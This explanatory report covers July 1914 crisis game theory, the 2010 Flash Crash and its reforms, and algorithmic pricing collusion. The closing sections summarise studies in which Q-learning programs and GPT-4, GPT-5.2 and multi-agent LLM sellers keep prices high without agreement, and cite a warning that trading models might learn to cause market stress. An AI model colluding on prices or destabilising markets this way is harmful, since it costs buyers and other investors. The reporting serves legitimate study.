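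The game above is a version of the stag hunt. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), doubts that such games explain wars. He argues that if lack of confidence were the only problem, a handful of governments should be able to solve it by talking. But assurances are less credible here than between hunters. A side that plans to strike gets 3 if its rival waits and only 1 if its rival strikes too, so it has a reason to promise peace even though it doesn't mean it. On 29 July, according to a Russian foreign ministry memorandum, officials discussed whether German diplomacy was sincere or was meant to "lull us to sleep" while Germany prepared.

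### Timetables and the belief in attack

The threshold of one half depends on how much a surprise attack is worth. If defence is strong, so that striking alone earns only 2 and waiting while the rival strikes still earns 0.9, a side should wait if it thinks there is at least a 5% chance that its rival will wait too. Europe's generals believed the payoffs were closer to those in the original table. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, Van Evera (1984) collected their statements and argued that this belief was a main cause of the war.

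Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, but the French general Ferdinand Foch offered a proof that faster-firing guns favoured the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the advantage grows to 10,000 bullets a minute. Foch left out that defenders lying behind cover are harder to hit than attackers running across a field.

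In the last week of July, this belief made even a day's delay seem dangerous. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, warned Austria on 30 July that every hour made matters worse. Some leaders also thought they could get a head start unnoticed. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently hoped to keep general mobilisation secret, but the German ambassador came to the ministry the next morning with one of the red posters announcing it.

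Governments detected most of one another's secret steps within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. Van Evera puts the largest lead anyone could have gained at two to four days. Not everyone thought such a lead mattered. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, seemed content at one point for Germany to mobilise two or three days after Russia, because German mobilisation was faster. Van Evera concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive", a much weaker claim than that fear of a first strike caused it.

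Jervis compares the armies with the navies. Everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns would inflict heavy losses on any fleet that attacked an enemy's ports, so each fleet prepared to defend itself. Britain and Germany had been bitter naval rivals for years, yet in July neither fleet felt the same pressure as the armies to strike first. Jervis thinks that if the generals had understood the power of defence, they would have hurried to dig trenches on their own side of the border, which would have alarmed no one.

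The plans made things worse because they left few ways to pause. Russia could mobilise and keep its army at home for weeks, but Germany's plan required it to seize the Belgian railway junction at Liège almost immediately, before the Belgians could fortify the gaps between the city's forts. The army had kept this even from Bethmann, who apparently learned of it only on 31 July. Germany also planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its forces, so every day of Russian preparation left Germany less time.

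On 1 August a mistaken report suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war, and the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that it was impossible. The general staff had stopped updating its separate plan for an eastern campaign the year before, and the trains were already scheduled for the west. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the army's railway section, later published a book arguing that the railways could have moved the army east. If he was right, the obstacle was the planners' lack of preparation for such a move, and perhaps Moltke's lack of nerve.

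Alliances spread the quarrel between Austria and Serbia to other countries. France and Russia had agreed in the 1890s that if Germany mobilised, both would mobilise at once. Germany's promise to Austria in early July made an Austrian war with Serbia much more likely, because Austria would hardly have risked facing Russia alone. But an alliance did not automatically bring a country into the war. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria, but decided that they were the aggressors and stayed neutral.

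### The promise that Russia could not make

Fearon argues that because war is costly, some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute should suit both sides better than fighting. An advantage to striking first can stop them from agreeing on one. Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 1, that whichever attacks first has a 60% chance of winning it, and that fighting costs each 0.05. Each expects 0.55 from a surprise attack and won't keep any peace that gives it less. The two shares would have to add up to 1.10, so no division can hold. If fighting costs each 0.15 instead, each needs only 0.45, and a peaceful division is possible.

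Fearon doesn't believe Europe was in the first situation. The same governments had lived at peace with the same weapons until July, and they worried about first strikes only late in the crisis. Striking first also had political drawbacks, since Bethmann needed the German Social Democrats and British opinion to see Russia as the aggressor. Fearon thinks the advantage of moving first reduced the number of bargains that could have held, leaving less room for mistakes.

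Every government had reasons to bluff. The Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted this warning because they had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann, concealed how firmly Germany stood behind Austria, and Fearon suggests that this is partly why the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, did not give Berlin a stronger warning until 29 July.

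Even if everyone had told the truth, they would still have faced a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war but at least one will have a reason to break the deal later. German leaders watched Russia build up its army and railways and expected to be in a worse position by about 1917. Fearon's model shows why that could tempt them to fight early.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the winner of a war keeps the prize forever. Keeping it forever is then worth 10. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only 40% from next year on, and war does it damage worth 2. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it waits, its stronger rival can limit it next year to what it would get by fighting then, which is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, or 1.8 in this year's terms. Even if the rival hands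 over this year's entire prize, worth 1, waiting is worth only 2.8, compared with 4 for fighting now.

A permanent division that gave the declining state 60% of the prize would be worth 6 to it, and both sides would prefer that to war. But the rival would have no reason to keep the deal once it was strong enough to demand more. Fearon thinks a Russian promise in 1914 to leave the Balkans alone would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Powell (2006) later argued that the advantage of striking first and the fear of future decline involve the same underlying commitment problem.

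Fearon does not say that this problem caused the war. Germany's leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, which would make little sense if they had already decided to fight Russia before it grew stronger. Fear of decline probably made them much more willing to risk war.

### Who wanted which war?

Paul Kennedy complained that historians have so much evidence about 1914 that they can find support for almost any theory. Levy and Vasquez quote him with some sympathy in *The Outbreak of the First World War*. The theory that nobody intended the war was popular between the world wars and again during the Cold War. A. J. P. Taylor named it "war by timetable" in 1969.

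The German historian Fritz Fischer had already attacked the idea in 1961. He argued that Germany bore the main responsibility, because its leaders feared unrest at home and Russia's growing strength, and used the crisis to fight while they could still win. He pointed to a list of sweeping war aims that Bethmann's office drew up in September 1914, and later to a meeting in December 1912 at which Moltke called for war, "the sooner the better". Neither is conclusive, since the list dates from after the fighting began and no declaration of war followed the meeting, but together they make it hard to believe that German leaders simply blundered into a war they dreaded.

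*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) re-examines Fischer's case. Marc Trachtenberg accepts that German leaders thought about war as a way to prevent decline, but he finds similar thinking in Russia and France and argues that Germany was reacting to Russian moves. He also rejects the view that mobilisation timetables made political leaders lose control to their generals. In earlier work he had argued that the men who ordered general mobilisation understood that it would very probably mean war. The Tsar's behaviour supports this argument. Nicholas cancelled the order once and hesitated for hours the next day, talking of the many men he would be sending to their deaths.

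A danger that one government understood was not necessarily clear to another. On 26 July Bethmann worried that Britain and France might encourage Russia without believing that "for us mobilization means war". His worry makes sense only if leaders in Berlin understood the danger and other governments might have taken the warning for a bluff.

Dale Copeland, who replied to Trachtenberg, thinks the powers only appear to resemble each other. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, while Russia and France would have preferred peace and mobilised because they correctly saw that war was days away. Stephen Schuker, the other respondent, adds that in Russia and France the talk of preventive war came largely from soldiers with little political power. Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, treats all the decisions as deliberate. He argues that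 small groups of men in each capital made them for reasons of state, knowing that the war might spread.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility more widely. It gives much more attention to Serbian nationalists, and to French and Russian leaders who tied their security to Serbia's. The title refers to statesmen who watched one another carefully but failed to see the scale of what they were about to cause. This is compatible with Herwig's view that the choices were deliberate, since a person can choose each step carefully and still be badly wrong about the outcome.

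Distinguishing between the possible wars clarifies much of the dispute. In 1990 the political scientist Jack Levy worked out how each government ranked a negotiated peace, a local war between Austria and Serbia, a continental war, and a world war that included Britain. On his reading, Germany preferred the local war, followed by a continental war, a negotiated peace, and a world war. He concluded that war was already likely when Princip fired, and that leaders had only a little room to manoeuvre, and less as the crisis went on.

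Austria wanted a local war and Germany urged it on, so the harm from the attack on Serbia was intended. Scholars disagree about whether the continental war was also intended. Copeland argues that Germany aimed for it, while Levy argues that Germany's leaders knowingly risked it but hoped for a smaller war. Levy's view seems to fit the events of July better, given how long Germany's leaders expected Russia to yield. No government appears to have aimed for the war that followed, which drew in Britain, lasted four years, killed around nine million soldiers and destroyed the German, Austrian and Russian monarchies.

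### Halt in Belgrade

The war was probably easiest to prevent on 5 July, when Germany could have refused to back an attack on Serbia. An early and clear British warning might also have worked, but Grey could not give one without splitting the cabinet. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought anyone gave to the terms of a settlement. He also points out that governments in a standoff have little reason to make concessions until war is close, so the pressure to compromise came at the same time as the mobilisation orders.

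The most promising compromise came from the Kaiser. On the morning of 28 July he finally read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum, decided that it removed every reason for war, and proposed that Austria occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and stop there until Serbia had carried out its promises. The plan would have given Austria a visible success while allowing Serbia to survive. Grey suggested much the same the next day.

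Bethmann passed the proposal on only that night, after Austria had declared war. He left out the Kaiser's view that war was no longer necessary, and told his ambassador in Vienna not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. He changed course only when he learned of Grey's warning that Britain was unlikely to stay out if France was drawn in. In the early hours of 30 July he urged Vienna to accept. Later that day Moltke urged Vienna to mobilise against Russia at once, and the Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, is said to have asked who was in charge in Berlin.

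By that evening Russia had ordered general mobilisation, and Bethmann stopped pressing. Berchtold had never liked the proposal. He told his fellow ministers on 31 July that occupying Belgrade would achieve nothing, even if Russia allowed it, because the Serbian army would still be intact and Austria would have to fight it again in two or three years, in worse conditions.

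## Automated trading and the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can respond to one another in thousandths of a second, with nobody watching, whereas governments in July 1914 usually took a day or two. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, such programs helped drive American share prices down by several percent and back up in little more than half an hour. They did this through feedback loops, which are easier to understand in a much slower case involving two booksellers.

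### A $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that both prices rose every day. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, and a few hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's.

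Each pricing rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and hoped its better customer ratings would attract a buyer despite its higher price. It would then have to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed a margin.

Each seller's rule used the other's price as its input, so every full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A price that grows by 26.8% a day from $100 passes $1,000 on the tenth day, $100,000 on the thirtieth and $10 million on the forty-ninth. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath would have asked $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06, and those prices would have stayed the same. Prices would have fallen if the product of the two factors had been below 1. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would have halved their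 prices about every 200 days.

A price limit in either program would have stopped the loop. If bordeebook had refused to go above $200, profnath would have stopped at $199.66. Neither program had one, and bordeebook's price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed. The next day its copy cost $106.23, and bordeebook's soon cost $134.97. The loop probably did no harm beyond a few lost sales, since buyers could wait. In a financial market, however, other people's orders go through at whatever price the programs have reached.

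### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A buyer gains $50 for every point the index rises and loses $50 for every point it falls, so investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and entirely by computer. The times and most of the figures below come from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint staff report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares.

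Investors had been nervous all day about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The report does not name the company, but Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash?* (2010) identifies it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

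Traders often tie the pace of a large sale to trading volume, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. But volume also includes contracts that the same few traders pass back and forth. Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 1,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 90 in the next. If traders then resell contracts among themselves until volume reaches 3,000 in a minute, the program sells 270 in the following minute, although no new buyer has arrived.

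Much of this reselling came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. At first they bought some of what the fund was selling. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their accumulated contracts. In the fourteen seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

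By then the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. If it kept to its 9% target, total trading must have averaged nearly 30,000 contracts a minute, about five times the average for the three previous days. The whole sale took about twenty minutes, but at that earlier average it would have taken well over two hours.

Other buyers were leaving, and at 2:45:28 the E-mini had standing offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. Terrence Duffy (2010), the CME's executive chairman, told the Senate later that month that in the last half-second before trading stopped, several participants sold 1,100 contracts and the price fell by 12.75 points, more than 1%. A safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The market reopened with an auction, as it did every morning, and the price steadied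 and began to climb.

Many shares kept falling. Firms that normally stood ready to buy had programs that paused when prices moved too far, so that someone could check the data for errors. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it drops to a chosen price, now reached a market with hardly any buyers. Some sold at "stub quotes", absurd prices such as a penny that dealers posted only because the rules required them always to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth around $40, briefly traded at one cent.

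By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares had almost returned to their prices before the drop. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades, using a 60% threshold that they chose afterwards. An investor whose shares had sold for half their 2:40 price did not meet the threshold, so that sale stood.

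### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people blamed the fastest traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined this claim using the exchange's record of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, which identified each of more than 15,000 accounts by a code. They used the first three days to pick out accounts that steadily bought and sold but never held large positions. They classed the 16 busiest of these as High Frequency Traders and the rest, just under 200 on a typical day, as Market Makers.

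The sixteen accounts did about 34% of all trading on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. At its average pace before the halt, the fund's program took less than two and a half minutes to sell as many contracts as both groups were willing to hold.

Kirilenko and colleagues also compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices. During the fall, this relationship changed for the Market Makers but showed no significant change for the High Frequency Traders, so there was little sign that the High Frequency Traders had panicked or fled. Even so, a habit of selling stock within seconds, which does no great damage when other buyers are waiting, makes things worse in a market that is running out of buyers.

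These traders were also quick to trade at the best price before it changed. On ordinary days they made about 34% of the sales to buyers already waiting at the best price, but 55% of the last hundred such sales before that price dropped. The pattern on 6 May was similar. Slower traders therefore often found that the price they had seen was no longer available.

Prices and holdings affect each other, and Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim in their 2017 paper about which caused which. But in a 2014 draft they wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. That still seems a fair reading, although the more careful 2017 version doesn't establish it.

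### The fund, the split market and the spoofer

In *Crash Cart*, a statement made the day after the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". The fund's sale is the obvious candidate for a single cause. During the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought, close to the 35,000 the fund had sold. Nanex, a data firm, objected that the fund's program had only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which pushes the price down less than selling to whoever is bidding. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that about half its orders did sell to existing bidders.

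The timing makes it harder to blame the fund alone. After the five-second halt, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, while the price was rising. The sale was evidently dangerous only when buyers were scarce. The fund had once made a sale of similar size over more than five hours, taking account of price and time, and doing so again would probably have avoided the worst of the crash. It would also have benefited the fund, since selling 35,000 contracts just ten points too low costs $17.5 million.

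A second explanation is that the market was too fragmented. American shares trade on many exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally keep prices in line by buying a share where it is cheap and reselling it elsewhere. When they stop, a large seller "only meets local buyers" (Menkveld 2017). *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen 2019) presents "suggestive evidence" that this happened. Yueshen wrote for INSEAD Knowledge that prices had diverged across venues just before the crash, and that the first shares to show these gaps were the first to crash. Fragmentation could explain why buying didn't arrive from other markets and why some shares fell so much further than others, but not why the E-mini fell first, because the E-mini trades in one place.

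In April 2015 the authorities presented a third explanation. British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, and the United States charged him with fraud and "spoofing", placing orders intending to cancel them. According to the CFTC (2015) complaint, his program placed four to six very large sell orders at a time, one price step apart, and kept moving them so that they stayed a little above the market and almost never traded. Other traders and their programs responded to the apparent supply by lowering their prices, which let Sarao make money on his real trades.

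On 6 May Sarao's program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The CFTC put the fake orders at $170 million to over $200 million, or 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016, the second person convicted of spoofing in American futures, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported. He also agreed to more than $38 million in penalties for manipulating the price on at least twelve days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention; he had already spent four months in a London jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributed the light sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" in finding other cheats.

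Navinder Sarao's guilty plea doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. He cancelled the main fake orders at 2:40, before the steepest fall. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a legal commentary, argues that his fake orders can't explain the crash because he did the same thing on so many other days. But the same act can have different effects under different conditions, just as smoking in a barn may be harmless on a hundred damp days and start a fire on a dry one. The CFTC said only that he "contributed to" an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He probably made a fragile market slightly worse, and the evidence doesn't show whether it would have crashed without him.

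Sarao meant to deceive other traders and take their money, so that part of the harm was intended. Prosecutors did not claim that he wanted share prices to collapse, and he did not need them to, since his method worked on quiet days. The crash therefore counts as unintended in the sense this report uses, though one person was cheating throughout the afternoon. The public did not learn of him for nearly five years. The official report of September 2010, about a hundred pages long, did not mention him.

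### Halts and price bands

A halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense, and gives buyers time to arrive. CME Group credits its five-second pause in E-mini trading with stopping the fall. It points out that the E-mini and the stock market had moved almost together until the pause, and that the stock market, which had no such pause, then kept falling. The company was defending its own product, but the comparison is good.

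American stock exchanges already had a market-wide trading halt, introduced after the crash of October 1987. It wasn't triggered in 2010 because it required a 10% fall. Under rules in force since 2013, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for fifteen minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Stock index futures have limits at the same three levels, and in 2020 they also had a 5% overnight limit, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020).

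Individual shares now have price bands. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, except near the end of the day, when the band is wider. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can sell it for less than $95. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes. These rules would have prevented the sales of Accenture shares for a penny. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, expected such reforms to help but didn't rule out another flash crash from a different cause.

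The price bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when a sharp fall at the opening led to nearly 1,300 trading pauses. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but they can't do this when either the fund or the shares in it have stopped trading. A pause that protects one security can therefore remove a price that traders need for another. An SEC staff memo found that many options on the most volatile funds also temporarily lost their quotes.

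Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to calm. In January 2016 China introduced rules that halted trading for fifteen minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two levels were so close that after the first halt investors had a strong reason to sell before the market reached the second. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system after four trading days.

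The American market-wide halts got their first real test in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic triggered them four times. The SEC asked the exchanges to study what had happened, and the resulting *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, with advice from large trading and investment firms. Investors in March 2020 also had good reason to sell, so those days are weak evidence of how the rules would work in a fall caused mainly by trading programs.

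Price bands are also automated, and they can fail. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes them allowed one class of Berkshire Hathaway shares, worth over $600,000 each, to trade at $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

### Traders that run on the same model

The programs of 2010 followed different rules but affected one another through the price. Traders that use the same AI model could trade the same way at the same time even without watching one another. A later case describes this kind of correlated choice among Claude coding agents. Suppose that each of a hundred traders has a 1% chance of selling everything on a given day. If they decide independently, ten or more will sell on the same day less than once in a million days. If all hundred follow one model, they will all sell about one day in a hundred. A regulator who examined only one trader would see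 a 1% risk in both cases.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and to act alike in a crisis. It also warned that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make it more likely.

Some evidence points the other way. In a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee ran a classic herding experiment with language models as the traders. Each model had a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people had. This is reassuring about bubbles in which investors copy one another, but not about the risk that copies of one model will act alike when they all receive the same clue.

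In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's market regulator, for waiting to see what AI would do. It urged them to run stress tests in which AI sets off a market shock.

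## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

The $23 million price was no use to either Amazon bookseller, and the loop ended soon after one of them noticed it. Owners have much less reason to step in when their pricing programs settle on a high price that people still pay. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another without an agreement. People can do this, at least in theory, and researchers have spent years testing whether programs do it too.

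### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each earns 50 per period when both charge the same high price. A shop that charges slightly less wins all the customers and earns almost 100. If the shops compete only once, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price barely covers costs. This has the same structure as the cap game, with prices instead of caps.

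Now suppose the shops compete every period and follow the strategy Nash described, in which once either shop cuts its price, the other charges only its costs from then on. A shop that undercuts gets 100 once and nothing afterwards. Let *d* be a shop's discount factor, its weight on the next period relative to this one. Keeping the price high is worth 50 + 50*d* + 50*d*² and so on, which adds up to 50/(1 − *d*). That is at least 100 whenever *d* is one half or more. If *d* is 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 500, compared with 100 from undercutting.

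High prices are harder to sustain when there are more sellers or when sellers react slowly. If ten shops share the 100, each gets 10, but a shop that undercuts can still take all of it, so *d* must be at least 0.9. If two shops have a *d* of 0.9 per week, the high price survives when a rival takes six weeks to notice a cut, but not when it takes seven. When a program checks its rivals' prices every few minutes, those rivals have almost nothing to gain from a secret cut.

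As in the cap game, repetition makes high prices possible but doesn't guarantee them, and many lower prices could last just as well. People usually need to talk to settle on one of the higher prices, and prosecutors can use their meetings and messages as evidence.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether pricing programs could keep prices high without communicating. They simulated two sellers with similar but not identical products, so a seller who charged slightly more lost only some of its customers. Each unit cost 1 to supply. In a single period of competition, both sellers would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. The programs could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the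 monopoly price.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. Each program kept a table of estimates of the total profit, now and later, from charging each possible price in each situation. A situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period, so there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table.

After each period the program updated one entry. Suppose the entry is 600, the program earns 30, and the best entry for the situation it now faces is 620. If the next period counts 95% as much as this one, the new estimate is 30 + 0.95 × 620, or 619. With a learning rate of 0.15, the program moves the entry 15% of the way there, to about 603. The program usually charged the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picked one at random to learn. At the settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, it chose at random about two-thirds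 of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% after a million.

The study measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits the programs gained. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, they gained between 70% and 90% of it on average. At the settings studied closely, the share was 85%, falling to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The high prices might have meant simply that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues tested trained pairs by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. In the next period, its rival cut its price too. The first program, now free to set its own price again, also kept it low, as if it had learned to expect the rival's reaction. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about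 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more profit than it gained.

After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This pattern fits punishment better than a simple drift back to a resting point. Programs that gave little weight to the future, or had no memory of past prices, also lost most of the extra profit, as expected if punishment had kept prices up.

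### Bad learning or real collusion?

With one mid-range pair of settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Many of the prices in the first year would be random. Few owners would accept this. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the algorithm in 2022 and saw no immediate reason for alarm. A cleverer competitor can also easily exploit Q-learning programs while they learn.

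Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin raised a different doubt after studying programs that bought and sold stored electricity. They argued that such programs may seem to collude because they explore too little. A program that stops experimenting early may never learn that undercutting is profitable, so its price stays high without any threat of punishment. Better programs should compete harder and shrink the problem if too little exploration is the main cause, but they could make it worse if the main cause is punishment.

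The forced price cuts answer Abada and Lambin's doubt well, at least for the programs that Calvano and colleagues tested. In about half of the closely studied runs, each program's prices were the best possible response to the other's. Over all the runs, the programs lost only about 0.2% on average by failing to find a better response, so they had not overlooked a large gain from undercutting.

However, the way a program explores matters. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices depend heavily on how programmers design the learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the programs in that study explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random still learn to collude in the full sense.

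The answers to the objection about speed are weaker, and for Q-learning the objection seems right. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the share of the possible gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The share recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that could still mean months in a real shop.

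### German petrol stations

Software for setting petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public authority, but there is no list of which stations bought the software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how often they adjusted prices, by how much, and how quickly they responded to a rival. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

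A station might buy pricing software because local competition had already changed, and the effects of that change could then be wrongly attributed to the software. To address this, Assad and colleagues used adoption by brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because a chain's decision is less likely to depend on competition around any one station.

Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose only at stations that adopted the software and had a competitor nearby. Assad and colleagues reported in a December 2020 draft that in places with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. An earlier working paper from the same year estimated the increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after both had adopted. If the software had only predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. The delay is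 also consistent with the programs learning to respond to each other.

The study is good evidence that adoption "may have softened competition", as two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put it in a shorter article with the same title. But it can't show how, because nobody could look inside the programs. Clark and Ershov also discuss possible collusion among firms that adopt the same software. Two stations with a common supplier might end up with high prices because of how the supplier built its product, without either program having learned anything about the other.

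### Language models as sellers

A language model is already trained, so it doesn't need years of practice in a market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. A separate agent set each seller's price for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a program.

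Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed by a few lines. In one, they repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either one without suspecting that the choice affected customers.

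Some agents warned in their notes against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with one of them. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up. Substituting notes about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. Worry about price wars therefore seems to partly explain the high prices, although only 221 of more than 88,000 sentences in the notes expressed it.

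The evidence of punishment is much thinner than for Q-learning. When a competitor's price was 0.10 lower, agents with the profit prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and agents with the sales prompt hardly reacted. In another test, Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, which should make undercutting more attractive, but prices barely changed. The agents may simply have learned to be wary of price cuts from their training text. Buyers pay the same whether high prices come from punishment or wariness, but wariness may leave an agent's owner worse off. When an agent with the profit prompt faced one with the sales prompt, the agent with the sales prompt charged less and earned more.

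In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and profits rose about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 still kept prices up, though apparently less profitably than GPT-4.

In theory, being able to talk makes it easier for sellers to keep prices high, but they don't always use that advantage. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents sell identical goods that cost 10 each. In each of ten rounds, the cheapest seller won the whole market, and all three could broadcast messages. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed steadily or stayed at 15 or more. One of five runs was collusive with basic instructions, none of five with added advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when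 the researchers also gave the agents a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. Rising prices also don't show that the agents would have punished a seller for cutting its price.

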